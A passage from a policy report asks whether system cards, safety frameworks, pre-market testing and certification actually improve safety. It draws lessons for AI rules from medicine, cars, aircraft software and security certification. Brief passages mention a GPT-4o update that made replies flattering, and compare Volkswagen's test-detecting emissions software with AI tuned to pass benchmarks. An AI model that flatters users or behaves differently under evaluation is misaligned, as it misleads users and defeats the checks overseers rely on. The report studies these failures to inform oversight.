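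These are sensible things to want from a document, but neither study examines whether writing it leads a developer to build a better model. Yang and colleagues' scoring also carries a risk, because it gives priority to items that many projects already report. If hardly any projects report whether a model gives the same answer twice, a card could leave that out and lose little of its score.

### Two paperwork rules in medicine

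Medicine has better evidence on whether paperwork changes results, because hospitals count deaths. The two best-known cases point in different directions.

The surgical checklist has 19 items, which include confirming the patient's identity, checking that she has had her antibiotics and accounting for all the sponges. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and somebody reads the items aloud. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and compared about 3,700 patients before with 3,950 after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The hospitals weren't chosen at random and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have had other causes. But observers also found that staff changed what they did, with the share of patients who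 got all six of the tracked safety steps rising from 34 to 57 per cent.

Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before they adopted a checklist to a similar number in the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
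|---|---|---|
| How it was introduced | Volunteers, with local leaders, training and feedback | Across the province, with public reporting of compliance |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. The checklist may still have had some effect there, since the figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, but they rule out a halving. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and three months may be too short for habits to change. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes after the patient has gone. I think the most likely explanation is the one the surgeon Lucian Leape gave in a commentary on the study, that in many operating theatres nobody was really using the checklist.

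Trial registration appears to have had a larger effect. Since 2000, researchers running large American trials have had to state in a public registry, before they have the results, which outcome they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

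The drop probably happened because researchers could no longer measure many outcomes and report only the one that improved. Among the 25 later trials, 12 did find a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, and several of those benefits might previously have been presented as the main result. This too is a before-and-after comparison of a small number of trials. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, but a drop this large is hard to explain by better care alone.

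Registering clinical trials made their published results more believable, but it didn't make any drug work better. More believable results are also a more realistic hope for AI documentation than fewer failures. Such requirements still need enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that American law required to report results within a year. They found that 41 per cent had done so on time, and that regulators had not yet fined anyone for missing the deadline.

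### When a document changes the work

A study's registry entry works because the researcher has to write it before knowing the results, and because an editor or a rival can later compare it with the published paper. A surgical checklist works when a second person is waiting for the answers and the surgeon can't start without them. If staff fill it in afterwards to satisfy a ministry, it records the operation but doesn't help the patient.

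Most of a system card is a record in this sense. The company writes it after testing, when it wants to release the model, and chooses which results to include. Under the EU's code, even the full model report can arrive after release, too late to affect the release decision it describes.

A safety framework is closer to a trial registry entry because it sets thresholds in advance, but developers can change them later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds were often vague, so there can be good reasons to change them. However, Mowshowitz now expects any frontier developer to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A trial registry keeps every dated version of an entry, so anyone can see if a researcher switched outcomes partway through.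 Developers could keep a similar record for individual tests by filing the test, the number of attempts and the pass mark with a regulator before running it. OpenAI showed that this is practical when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance.

A rule like the surgical pause would have suited the GPT-4o update that made the model's replies flattering. Nobody could have released the update until a named manager had answered the expert testers' objections in writing.

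## What happened when drugs, medical devices and cars had to meet standards before sale?

Drugs, medical devices and cars have had to meet standards before sale for decades, so researchers have been able to study the effects. Cars have become much safer under rules that let manufacturers certify their own products. Medical devices that reached the market with less evidence have tended to be recalled more often, but it is hard to prove that having less evidence was the reason. For drugs, economists have measured the cost of required testing better than its benefit. For years, diesel cars passed increasingly strict laboratory tests while polluting far above the limits on the road.

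### Two ways to miscount device recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices by two main routes. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need only "510(k) clearance". The manufacturer gets this by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often with laboratory tests alone.

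Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71 per cent) had been cleared through the 510(k) route and 21 (19 per cent) had gone through premarket approval, while eight were exempt from review. These figures alone are not strong evidence for stricter testing because they don't account for how many devices took each route.

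In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) tracked every device that reached the market by either route between 2008 and 2017, including those never recalled. They followed the devices until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
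| Devices with a recall in the most serious class | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Of the 232 devices with a recall in the most serious class, 216 had taken the easier route to market instead of premarket approval, because almost all devices do. After adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and their rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high.

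The FDA requires stricter review for devices such as pacemakers because a fault in them can kill. A higher failure rate among these devices would not show that strict testing makes devices fail. Similarly, intensive-care patients die more often than outpatients, despite getting more care, because they are sicker. Comparisons of incidents at AI developers will have the same problem, because the EU's heavier duties apply to the models that can do the most damage.

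### Similar devices under different rules

A better comparison is between similar devices under different rules. In the 2000s, American regulators wanted evidence that a high-risk device helped patients, while European rules mainly required that it be safe and perform as its manufacturer intended. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010.

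By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27 per cent) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 per cent). After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and size of company, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the devices approved first in Europe. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is probably real but could be modest.

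Manufacturers chose where to apply first and may have taken their less proven devices to Europe. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 103 also had no American approval by the end of the study. Some may have failed to satisfy the FDA, which would mean the stricter rules worked. Manufacturers may never have submitted others because the American market wasn't worth the expense.

Getting devices later may also have protected American patients, however good or bad the tests were. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found that heart devices reached the American market three to seven years after the European one. By then, doctors had used them on European patients, and manufacturers had had time to fix or abandon the worst devices. A country that tested nothing but waited five years might get some of the same benefit.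 AI developers usually release a model in many countries within days or weeks, so countries have little time to learn from each other's experience.

European safety data was also hard to check. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of US and European studies, describes an attempt to get details, including the clinical evidence, on 192 devices that British regulators had issued alerts about. Only four manufacturers supplied the details. Hwang and colleagues found published results for the main trials of only 37 of 75 major innovations.

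### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled medical devices are the closest parallel to general-purpose AI, because much of what can go wrong is in software trained on data. Most help radiologists read scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 such devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Nearly all had come through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a new trial on patients.

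Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. This is what one would expect if the review missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed.

Lee and colleagues then compared devices by the evidence described in the FDA's public summaries. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

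This correlation could arise even if validation had no effect. Careful companies may both run clinical studies and write better software. A company may also have validated a device without the FDA's summary mentioning it. Faults are also more likely to be found in devices with more users, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for how many people used each device. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but 99 per cent of the recalled units.

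They also did not adjust for whether a device was pure software or included a machine. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adjusted for this in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, using a largely overlapping set of 903 devices.

| Type of AI-enabled device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Reported no such study | 218 | 7.8% |
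| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Hardware could explain a lot of the apparent benefit of clinical studies. Suppose that manufacturers recall 12 per cent of devices with hardware and 2 per cent of those without, and that clinical studies make no difference. If 60 per cent of the unstudied devices contain hardware but only 20 per cent of the studied ones do, the recall rates will be 8 per cent and 4 per cent. The unstudied devices would look twice as risky because of their moving parts and sensors. (The 60 and 20 per cent are invented.)

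The threefold gap shrinks to very little in Ren and colleagues' full model. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

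The model may instead understate the effect of a clinical study, because it also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If skipping a study lets through a fault that leads to complaints and then a recall, adjusting for the complaints removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure. The true effect could therefore lie between Ren and colleagues' estimate and the raw gap. To find out, a regulator would have to introduce the requirement for some devices before others, ideally at random.

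Ren and colleagues also found that 31 devices had reports of usage problems, such as people using the device in ways its manufacturer did not expect, and that 12 of those devices had a recall. These problems occurred even though the devices have a stated medical purpose and trained users.

The 510(k) route has another weakness that AI rules could reproduce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that a device can gain clearance by resembling an earlier device that itself had little clinical evidence, so gaps in evidence carry over from one device to the next. The EU code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is similarly safe to an earlier one, which could have the same effect. Small differences between successive models could add up until the fifth is very different from the one that outsiders examined.

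### What drug testing cost

Since 1938, US law has required manufacturers to show that new drugs are safe. The FDA used that law to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. The scandal still helped pass a stricter law in 1962, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the time limit on the agency's decisions.

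Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the 15 years up to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier sales of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. The model forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962.

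Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 drugs a year to the law. He concluded that patients lost much more by going without useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equal to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

The forecast is the weak point because the shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and advances in toxicology might have led companies to run longer and costlier tests even without a new law. Grabowski and colleagues proposed a comparison with Britain, whose drug companies were similar but worked under different rules.

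Peltzman had made a rough version of that comparison himself. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, and from 1966 to 1971 only 0.52 times as many. American introductions therefore fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain's, compared with 66 per cent relative to Peltzman's forecast. The effect appears smaller when measured against Britain than against the forecast, but still large. The British comparison may understate it, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to consider the American rules.

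In its defence, the FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this in most lists of important drugs. The experts whose ratings Peltzman used classed fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs as ineffective, both before and after the law.

Peltzman's paper leaves out the effect on drug safety, so it can't settle whether the law was worthwhile. Its estimates are also for a system where nobody may sell a drug until an official approves it. The frontier AI laws require no such approval, so they should cause less delay, but they also give regulators less power to keep a bad product off the market.

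Even compulsory trials miss some dangerous drugs. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 per cent of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later came off the market, and that this share did not differ between the four five-year periods. As the rule of three implies, a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, and millions of people may then take the drug.

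### Drug reviews against a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has had to meet deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter published corrected figures, maintained that the conclusion held and said the FDA's own records also had mistakes. The 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem in the corrected figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

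Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question using 337 drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved then had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers rushed the last steps, such as consulting outside experts and writing label warnings, but did not test this directly.

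The figure of 6.9 is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent interval from about 1.5 to 32. If around 3 per cent of American drugs eventually leave the market for safety reasons, a sample of 337 would contain only about ten withdrawals, and reclassifying two or three of them could change the result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report that they found no robust or statistically significant link after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other plausible causes. Nardinelli had also criticised the 2008 study on the FDA's behalf, so he was defending his own agency, but the small number of withdrawals lends some support to their objection.

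The possible link matters for AI because AI testers have far less time. The FDA's deadline for an ordinary drug was 12 months, later cut to 10. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before OpenAI released it. A law that requires outside testing without setting a minimum testing period could produce the same last-minute rush.

### Cars whose makers certify themselves

An American car manufacturer doesn't need government approval before selling a new model. It certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars to check compliance, investigates defects and can order recalls. This system resembles the frontier AI laws more than drug approval does, except that car standards specify what the product must do. For example, a seat belt must withstand a stated force, and injury measurements from a crash-test dummy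 must stay within stated limits.

NHTSA estimated in 2015 that safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives on American roads between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. The agency starts with studies of how much each technology reduces the risk of death, then calculates how many more people would have died without it. For example, it estimates that a seat belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45 per cent. If 55 people wearing belts died in crashes, about 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved 45.

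NHTSA's total estimates the lives saved by the technologies, and the standards account for only part of it. The total includes equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it and improvements that no standard ever required. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved, but they work only if people wear them. Belt use rose from about 14 per cent of Americans in the early 1980s to 86 per cent in 2012, and state laws that required people to buckle up were a large part of the reason. Without those laws, a standard requiring belts in cars would have saved far fewer lives.

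Peltzman had argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards saved no lives overall. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required equipment. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast based on the years before regulation and found no such benefit. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, so the equipment saves some occupants at the expense of pedestrians. His method has the same flaw as his drug study, because anything else that made roads more dangerous in the late 1960s would make the law look less effective.

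Later researchers tested more directly whether people drive less carefully when they are better protected. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states that passed seat-belt laws at different times, which helped separate the laws' effects from nationwide trends. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more careless driving, but the benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA assumed. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found signs of riskier driving among people in Washington State who had airbags and antilock brakes. Drivers may well respond differently to different equipment, but nobody has shown that their response cancels out the overall gains from car safety.

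Customers could react to AI testing in a similar way. An airline that sees a 200-page system card might stop checking its chatbot's refunds, and end up with more wrong refunds even though the model is slightly better. This is a guess by analogy with drivers, but a company could test it by measuring how often staff check the chatbot's answers before and after they see the card.

### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

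Until 2017, European regulators tested a new car's exhaust only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of gentle acceleration and constant speeds. The limits for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, became steadily stricter. In 2017 Germany's environment agency estimated how much of these gases diesel cars built to each standard emitted on the road.

| European standard | Limit (mg per km) | Estimated emissions on the road (mg per km) | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit |
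|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 250 | 674 | 2.7 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 906 | 5.0 |
| Euro 6 (early models) | 80 | 507 | 6.3 |

Emissions on the road rose by about a third when the limit fell from 250 to 180, but a regulator looking only at laboratory results would have seen emissions falling steadily.

Volkswagen, the most notorious offender, installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only then. Researchers at West Virginia University came across the problem in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit. When American regulators questioned Volkswagen, it at first blamed technical faults. It admitted to the software in September 2015, only after the regulators made clear that they would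 not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

Manufacturers could produce most of the European gap without a secret program of that kind. They knew the test in advance, so they could design the emission controls to work well at its speeds and temperatures and much less well elsewhere. An AI developer that tunes its model to a familiar benchmark can produce the same kind of gap without meaning to deceive anyone.

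From September 2017, new European models also had to pass a test on public roads, with instruments attached to the exhaust. The rules at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then 1.43 times from 2020. Tests by the German motoring club ADAC found that diesels approved under the new rules emitted roughly three-quarters less nitrogen oxide than earlier Euro 6 cars. Manufacturers had better technology by then, and the scandal had given them other reasons to use it. But the improvement was far greater than earlier reductions in the limit had achieved, so adding a road test probably mattered more than lowering the limit. The road test still covers only a set range of temperatures and driving styles, and cars can pollute more outside that range.

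OpenAI's replay of past conversations is a step in the same direction, but it is less independent than the road test because the company did the measuring itself.

### When the comparison with AI is fair

Each of these industries had advantages that made it easier to write a standard and to find out whether it worked.

| Product | Does it stay the same after the test? | Is its use defined? | Is it known how it fails? | Is there an agreed measure of harm? |
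|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Mostly, apart from wear and software updates | Yes | Largely, from decades of crash investigations | Deaths and injuries per mile |
| Drug | Yes | Yes, though doctors also prescribe drugs for other conditions | Partly; rare side effects can be a surprise | Deaths and illness, compared with an untreated group |
| AI-enabled medical device | Usually, until an update | Yes | Partly, such as a missed tumour | Diagnostic errors, though studies often count recalls instead |
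| General-purpose AI model | Often not | No | For some tasks and attacks | No single measure |

A drug trial from 2010 is still evidence about the same pill today because the pill hasn't changed, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. When a product has a defined use, testers also know which failures to look for and who should take part. Drug companies can recruit patients with the disease, but a general-purpose model has no such defined group of users.

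Car standards also came after the harm. Investigators already knew that steering columns crushed drivers' chests, so engineers could design a collapsible column and regulators could require it. For the catastrophic risks in the AI laws, testers are trying to prevent events that have mostly not happened. If those events never occur, death counts can't show whether testing prevented them or the risk never existed.

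The airline's chatbot resembles drugs, medical devices and cars much more closely than the underlying model does. If the airline uses a fixed version for refunds only, it can define a failure and count wrong refunds per thousand requests. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for such a product and check it in use. This suggests that the evidence from cars and devices supports testing requirements for particular AI products better than it supports general duties on model developers.

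Some of the methods carry over to both. Regulators can test under ordinary conditions, vary the test so that nobody can design for it, and phase in a requirement so that researchers have a comparison group. They also need figures on how much people use each model. Without them, researchers using the incident reports that the new laws require would repeat the mistake of the early recall studies, which counted failures without adjusting for use and so mistook the most common products for the most dangerous.

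## Does certification make software more dependable or secure?

Airliner software has an excellent safety record and must meet one of the most demanding standards in engineering, but nobody has shown that the standard is the reason. The evidence on security certificates is more discouraging. Products certified at higher levels have about as many recorded flaws as those certified at lower levels, though the flaws tend to be less severe. When researchers built an online shop full of known faults, all six scanning services they tried certified it while serious faults remained.

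### Certifying the work or the result

Certification is a formal finding, before sale, that a product meets a standard. Some standards specify a result, such as a limit on the injuries a crash-test dummy may suffer. Most software standards instead specify a process, including which documents the developer writes, who reviews the code and what the tests cover. A team could document every requirement of an airline's refund program, review every line and file every test record, and the program could still pay the wrong amounts because somebody misread the airline's rules at the start.

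Regulators settled on requiring particular development processes partly because no practical amount of testing can prove a very low failure rate. A process is also easier to write into a general standard, since an autopilot and a fuel gauge fail in different ways but both need requirements, reviews and tests. But compliance is only indirect evidence of safety. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that nothing in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, directly measures the software's effect on safety, or even its correctness.

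The frontier AI laws also regulate processes, not failure rates.

### Aircraft software at the strictest level

Under DO-178C, an aircraft manufacturer works out what would happen if a piece of software failed. Software whose failure could bring down the plane belongs to Level A, and software whose failure would have no effect on safety belongs to Level E. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives in the previous version, DO-178B. All 66 apply at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. DO-178C, issued in 2012, mainly added guidance on newer programming methods. Developers must write plans, requirements and designs, and trace each requirement to its code and tests. People outside the development team must carry out some of the checks.

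Most of the difference between Levels A and B comes from a rule that tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program pays a refund only if the airline cancelled the flight and the passenger has not rebooked. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails and one where only the second fails. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. This forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

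The rule is expensive, and there is little evidence that it finds many errors. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council expert committee, cites a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. In the same survey, 59 per cent said it rarely revealed errors, and 12 per cent said it never did. The report also cites a comparison of software certified at Levels A and B, which found no discernible difference in the number of remaining defects, many of them serious.

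This comparison is better evidence against one costly rule than against the whole standard, because Level B software must meet almost all the same objectives. Level A software may also be harder to write, in which case the extra testing could have removed defects that the comparison doesn't show.

### A good record with several possible causes

When Rushby was writing, nobody had attributed the crash of an airliner in passenger service to a software error. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software followed a dangerous specification by acting on readings from a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushing the nose down.

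Rushby had seen the same pattern in earlier, less deadly incidents, where essentially all the failures came from poor requirements and none from programming errors. Since DO-178C mainly checks that the code meets its requirements, it protects less against mistakes in the requirements. An AI developer can likewise run every test in its safety framework properly and still miss a harm that the framework left out.

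Even with those crashes, airliner software fails far less often than most software. Rushby gives several possible reasons besides the standard. Investigators examine every accident and publish what they learn, aircraft designs change slowly, and the few companies that build these systems have long experience and a culture of safety. The National Research Council committee thought this culture probably explained much of the record, and that the standard might help mainly by encouraging it.

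Airlines don't fly comparable planes with uncertified software, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. According to Graydon and Holloway, nobody has measured whether following the standard correlates with flying safely. Even if it does, the reason might be that careful developers tend both to follow the standard and to build safe software. Several participants in a workshop they organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would keep building safe software if the standards disappeared. A standard could still be useful if it kept weaker teams out of the industry, taught them good practice, or gave officials grounds to refuse a bad design.

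Rushby offers a rough calculation of how much Level A certification might contribute:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is flawed × chance that flawed software fails

Suppose that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which might show that even flawed software would fail less than once in 1,000 hours. To explain the record, certification then only has to reduce the chance that the software is flawed to about 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³). The inputs are guesses, and Rushby admits to taking shortcuts, but the calculation shows how much of a good record can come from testing for which the standard gives no credit.

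The National Research Council committee wanted regulators to stop treating a good process as proof that software is dependable. It recommended that developers state what their software will do, under what conditions and how dependably, and then supply evidence that an outsider can assess. Some AI developers now use a similar approach, called a safety case. Safety cases can also be badly made. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

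### Higher security levels and similar numbers of flaws

The Common Criteria are an international standard for the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smartcards. A manufacturer states which security features its product has and chooses one of seven assurance levels, and an independent laboratory checks the claims. Higher levels require more design documents, more testing and tighter control of how the developer works. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

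Microsoft spent many millions on a level 4 evaluation of Windows 2000, and the evaluation finished about three years after the product's release. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, the company also listed likely attacks and used programs that search code for errors. Before it was certified, Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities. It later passed an evaluation against the same requirements, so the two systems received equivalent certificates despite this difference. The example comes from a National Research Council committee member who took part in the work at Microsoft, so it is not independent.

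In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) made a much broader comparison. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products' names and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a check of 100 certificates, 89 per cent of the matches were correct. They found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products. Of these vulnerabilities, 59 per cent were disclosed after the product was certified and 41 per cent were already public.

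Janovsky and colleagues examined whether stricter certification went with better security. They excluded smartcards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database, and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that higher certification levels go with fewer or milder flaws.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
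|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

The correlation between a product's overall certification level and its number of flaws is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with the severity of those flaws is −0.28, which Janovsky and colleagues call strong, but it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in severity ranks. It could also arise because simpler products are easier to certify at high levels and have less that can go badly wrong.

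The data on the number of flaws is also weak. Only 13 per cent of the certificates matched any product in the database, so most of the products with no recorded flaws may be missing from it. More people also look for flaws in popular products. The study compares certified products only with each other, so it can't show whether having a certificate is better than having none.

### What the certificate leaves out

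Manufacturers can often exclude a troublesome feature from the configuration the laboratory evaluates. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. The evaluators probably never tested the network connection, where many buyers would expect an attack.

The National Research Council committee compares the Common Criteria to judging a building's security by inspecting the door locks. Evaluators concentrate on security features such as passwords and access controls, but a programming mistake anywhere in the product can let an attacker in. Microsoft believed that Server 2003 was more secure because its programmers had made fewer such mistakes, but the evaluators didn't examine the code at that level of detail.

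An AI certificate could have the same limitation. A laboratory might certify that a model refuses to help with weapons, and an airline could reasonably but wrongly take the certificate to mean that its chatbot is safe to connect to passengers' bookings.

### An online shop with 35 planted faults

Shops that take card payments online must show their bank that they meet the card industry's security standard. Most are small, so they fill in a questionnaire about their own practices and hire a company to scan their website every three months. Usually, only shops with more than a million transactions a year need an on-site audit.

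In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the industry's security scans by building a working online shop with 35 faults. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered a scan, fixed only what the scanning service told them to fix, and repeated this until the shop passed.

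| Scanning service | Approved by the card industry's council? | Faults found, out of 29 | Faults the shop had to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 9 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 3 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had major faults. When the best service certified it, the shop still had seven faults that the rules required it to fix. Five of the six also found faults that they didn't make the shop fix. For example, every service noticed that outsiders could reach the shop's database over the internet, but only two required a repair.

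The scanners were best at finding problems that they could read off the server, such as an expired certificate. None found either of the two login forms where an attacker could type in database commands, a well-known and serious fault, although they did test for it. Each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, and the one that sent the most found fewer faults than Scanner 2, which sent 64,000. The login fault is hard to find from outside. The researchers also tried four general website scanners, and only one caught even one of the two forms. A scan can't detect the six remaining faults, because they concern how the shop stores passwords and card details. For those, the bank has to rely on a small shop's own answers to the questionnaire.

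Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found at least one fault that should have prevented certification on 1,031 of them (86 per cent). They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. The most common such fault, on 63 per cent of sites, was failing to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere were genuine. An attacker would need some effort to exploit that, so card details were not necessarily easy to steal from the faulty sites.

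This experiment gives a detection rate for each tester, which the public record of AI testing lacks. A regulator could plant faults in the same way to decide which AI evaluators to approve. The test would have to be demanding, because the card industry's council already makes scanning companies pass a trial on one of the council's own websites before approving them.

### Certificates and updates

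Like a test result, a certificate covers only one version of a product. The National Research Council committee cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those (79 per cent) developers had introduced the defect while changing the software after release. Even a perfect evaluation of the first version would have missed most of these faults.

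If every change required a new evaluation, devices would stay open to attack while their manufacturers waited for approval to install security fixes. The Common Criteria allow manufacturers to make minor changes without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates issued after a vulnerability became known. One only revised the instructions so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. In several, a flaw was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, for reasons given in a document that the public can't see.

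Shared components make it harder to know which certificates are out of date. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated cryptographic keys. Janovsky and colleagues used software to link the flaw to 16 certificates and find 119 more that referred to those 16. Estonia's identity cards had an affected chip, but the government didn't learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. EU members had received an incident report in June, but it listed other products.

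A general-purpose AI model is also a component shared by many products. If its developer finds a fault in one version, a regulator that has certified an airline's chatbot needs to know which version the chatbot uses.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

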